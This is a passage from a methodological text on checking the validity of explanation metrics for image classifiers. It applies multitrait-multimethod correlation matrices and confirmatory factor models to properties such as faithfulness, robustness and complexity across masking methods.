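| OUT-EmbDist | 0.21 | 0.76 |

For EmbCos, the correlations of 0.70 and 0.80 between different methods are far above 0.24 and 0.23, which is the study's best evidence that a metric measures the intended property. This evidence is limited because the raters also judged lists of tokens. Their agreement with EmbCos shows that it can identify coherent lists, but not that the lists represent the concepts well. IN-EmbDist hardly agrees with the human ratings despite a reliability above 0.9, so high reliability did not guarantee validity.

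The reliability cutoff may also have removed a useful metric. LLM-Score correlated at 0.67 with the human ratings of the input side, close to the 0.70 for IN-EmbCos. If LLM-Score's reliability were 0.8, correcting for its noise would raise the 0.67 to 0.75, slightly above the highest possible corrected value for IN-EmbCos. Averaging three runs would raise that reliability to 0.92, but each run cost about a dollar per concept.

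### Choosing properties and methods for attributions

The natural design for attribution metrics would cross three traits (faithfulness, robustness and complexity) with three methods (mean, blur and noise masking), but some of those combinations don't exist. Entropy, a complexity metric, is computed from the attributions alone, so its score is the same whatever the mask. Entering it three times would produce correlations of exactly 1, which would falsely suggest perfect convergent validity. Robustness metrics add a little noise, but they do so to test whether the explanation changes, not to destroy information.

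Desai and colleagues had a similar problem with AI benchmarks, which rarely measure every concept in every format. They tested the effect of format only on concepts whose benchmarks used more than one format. An analyst of explanation metrics can also restrict the properties, or choose a method that applies to all of them:

| Properties | Methods | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| High-end ordering, low-end ordering, magnitude accuracy | Mean, blur and noise masking | Covers only faithfulness |
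| Faithfulness, robustness | Black or blurred patches | Leaves out complexity |
| Faithfulness, robustness, complexity | Pixels, square patches or image segments as units | Doesn't test the baseline value |
| Faithfulness, robustness, complexity | Different neural networks | Tests whether results generalise, not implementation choices |

The first design divides faithfulness into three properties:

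- **High-end ordering** is whether the explanation finds the most important patches. The score is the AOPC from MoRF deletion, stopped after 15% of the patches.
- **Low-end ordering** is whether it finds the least important patches. The score is the area under the LeRF curve, also stopped at 15%.
- **Magnitude accuracy** is whether the attributions have the right sizes. The score is faithfulness correlation, computed on random sets of patches.

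Crossing these three properties with three masks gives nine metrics and 36 correlations between them. Nine pairs of metrics share a property, nine share a mask and 18 share neither. The patches, images, networks and output measure should stay the same for all nine metrics, but each metric needs its own random draws. Stopping at 15% keeps the high-end and low-end tests from becoming equivalent, as they are in the loan model.

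This design still has a flaw, because the two ordering scores average points on a curve while magnitude accuracy uses a correlation coefficient. If the ordering scores agree with each other more than with magnitude accuracy, it may be because they are aggregated the same way.

It also treats removal order as part of the property, although most studies treat it as an implementation choice. Campbell and Fiske accept that one researcher's method may be another's trait. They reanalysed tests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary, each with a social and an abstract version. The three social versions were supposed to measure social intelligence, but their average correlation was 0.28. Tests that differed in both skill and version averaged 0.33, so social intelligence failed the second criterion. If memory, comprehension and vocabulary are treated as the traits instead, the relevant correlations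 are those between the two versions of each test, which are 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47 respectively. Comprehension and vocabulary therefore show some validity, but memory does not.

The calculation is the same under either labelling. Switching the labels swaps the roles of pairs that share a removal order and pairs that share a mask, and pairs that share neither keep the same role.

### Crossings that include complexity

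The unit of explanation works as a method for all three main properties. With patches as the unit, a researcher can add up the attributions within each patch, then compute entropy from the totals, measure how much the totals change when the input does, and delete whole patches in order.

The choice of unit can greatly change a complexity score. If 100 pixels share all the attribution equally, the entropy over pixels is 4.61. The entropy over patches is also 4.61 when each pixel lies in a different patch, but it is 0 when all the pixels lie in one 10×10 patch. If complexity is measurable in its own right, entropy over pixels should still correlate more with entropy over patches than with a deletion score over pixels.

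Using networks as the methods is convenient because the public LATEC scores already cover three networks for each dataset. If robustness scores correlated across networks, that would show that some explainers are consistently more robust, but not that different ways of measuring robustness agree, because every score would come from the same formula.

### Which cells published studies can fill

The masking correlations from Gevaert and colleagues, roughly 0.7 to 0.9 on ImageNet, fill six of the nine shared-property cells in the first design. Rong and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between MoRF and LeRF with mean-colour masking, which fills one shared-mask cell. Together, these correlations appear to strongly support grouping by property.

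The two sets don't belong in one matrix because the first measures agreement about images and the second measures agreement about explainers. Cells for magnitude accuracy under different masks, and for pairs that share neither property nor mask, would need new calculations. The LATEC scores can't fill these cells because they don't repeat each metric with several masks.

Campbell and Fiske also warn that correlations shrink when the sample covers only a narrow range of a trait, especially if the range is narrow for some traits and wide for others. A set of gradient explainers might differ greatly in complexity but little in faithfulness. The faithfulness metrics would then correlate weakly with one another even if they were sound.

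If metrics of one property still fail to correlate in an adequate sample, Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one of them does, or the trait is not a single thing. For example, if deletion with mean colour and deletion with blur disagree, both masks may produce images too strange for the network to process sensibly, or blur may leave too much information in place. "Faithfulness" may also have no meaning until the researcher chooses a reference, as with the loan applicant.

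### Fitting a confirmatory model

Comparing average correlations gives only a rough estimate of how much of a metric's variance comes from the property it is meant to measure and how much from its method. A confirmatory factor model estimates both shares for each metric. The analyst specifies in advance which factors each metric depends on and fixes its other loadings at zero.

In the model with correlated traits and correlated methods, every metric loads on one property factor and one method factor. Deletion with blur, for example, would load on high-end ordering and on blur. The properties may correlate with each other, and so may the methods. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, 2026) consider this model the closest to the original logic of the matrix, but say it often fails in practice.

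Small designs fail because the model can't estimate more parameters than the correlation matrix has variances and covariances, and a matrix for p metrics has only p(p + 1)/2 of these. The table compares the model with two simpler alternatives, correlated uniqueness and a model that omits one method factor.

| Design | Variances and covariances | Parameters, correlated methods | Parameters, correlated uniqueness | Parameters, one method omitted |
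|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 properties, 2 methods | 10 | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 properties, 2 methods | 21 | 22 | 21 | 18 |
| 2 properties, 3 methods | 21 | 22 | 16 | 18 |
| 3 properties, 3 methods | 45 | 33 | 30 | 28 |

When a model has more parameters than data, infinitely many solutions fit equally well, and the model is called "not identified". When it has as many parameters as data, it may fit perfectly whatever the data are, so the fit is not evidence that the model is right. The correlated-methods model needs at least three properties and three methods, or more of one to make up for fewer of the other.

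Even then, a large enough matrix doesn't guarantee a unique solution. These two sets of values have very different meanings:

| | Variance from property (a²) | Variance from method (b²) | Correlation between properties (c) | Correlation between methods (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Second solution | 0.495 | 0.245 | 0.60 | 0 |

Both solutions predict correlations of 0.50 between scores that share a property, 0.54 between scores that share a method, and 0.30 between scores that share neither. The data are therefore not enough to determine whether the property accounts for a quarter or half of the variance in each score. Adding more properties or methods with the same loadings would only repeat these three correlations. Measuring reliability wouldn't help either, since property and method together account for 74% of the variance in both solutions.

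Real loadings vary, which can make a unique solution possible. But if they are similar, small sampling errors can change the estimates a lot. This probably explains some of the failures that Marsh and colleagues describe. The program may fail to converge, or it may estimate correlations that no real data could have, or a negative variance. For example, a metric with estimated loadings of 0.9 on its property and 0.6 on its method would have 0.81 + 0.36 = 117% of its variance explained, leaving −17% for noise. Such failures occur even when the data are simulated from the model itself.

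### What the simpler models assume

One remedy is to keep the method factors but assume they are uncorrelated, which forces the second solution in the example. If the methods actually correlate at 0.5, this solution doubles the estimated share of variance that comes from the property.

The correlated uniqueness model replaces method factors with correlations between the unexplained parts of metrics that use the same method. It can represent an effect specific to blur, but not one that blur and mean colour share, because it attributes anything shared across methods to the property. In the example, it would also assign 49.5% of the variance to the property, but a good fit wouldn't show that the property accounts for that much.

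The third alternative omits the factor for one method, which becomes the reference. If mean colour is the reference, the property factors represent faithfulness as measured with mean colour, including any bias it introduces. The factors for blur and noise then represent departures from mean colour. This makes sense when one method is an accepted standard, but no mask has that status, and choosing a different reference would change the meaning of every property factor.

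Marsh and colleagues report that experts don't agree on which model is best. They recommend measuring each combination of trait and method several times, estimating the correlations between these combinations without measurement error, and testing the criteria directly on the averages. They illustrate this with data from 18,047 school students on five traits, such as interest and achievement, in each of five subjects.

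That approach could work for explanation metrics when the rows are thousands of images. Each of the nine metrics could be run three times with different random draws, giving 27 columns. It would not work with the 17 explainers in LATEC, since 27 columns can't be analysed this way with only 17 rows. Explainer averages call for something simpler:

1. Estimate each metric's reliability by splitting the images into halves, and correct the correlations for noise.
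2. Average the corrected correlations within each kind of cell.
3. Subtract the average for a shared method from the average for a shared property.
4. Resample whole families of explainers and repeat the calculation to get a margin of error.

The small number of explainers may be why researchers have computed correlations between explanation metrics without fitting a model with both property and method factors. Tomsett, Gevaert, Stassin, Klein, Saifullah and their colleagues did not fit one, and Li and colleagues reported the matrix without fitting one. Xiao and colleagues fitted a confirmatory model to the experts' ratings of summaries, but its only factors were the four qualities. The model fitted well, with a correlation of 0.86 between coherence and relevance. Leaving out rater factors probably did little harm, since sharing a rater added nothing to the correlations. Leaving out method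 factors could matter more for deletion scores, because the choice of mask can reverse the ranking of explainers and a method effect could then look like a property.
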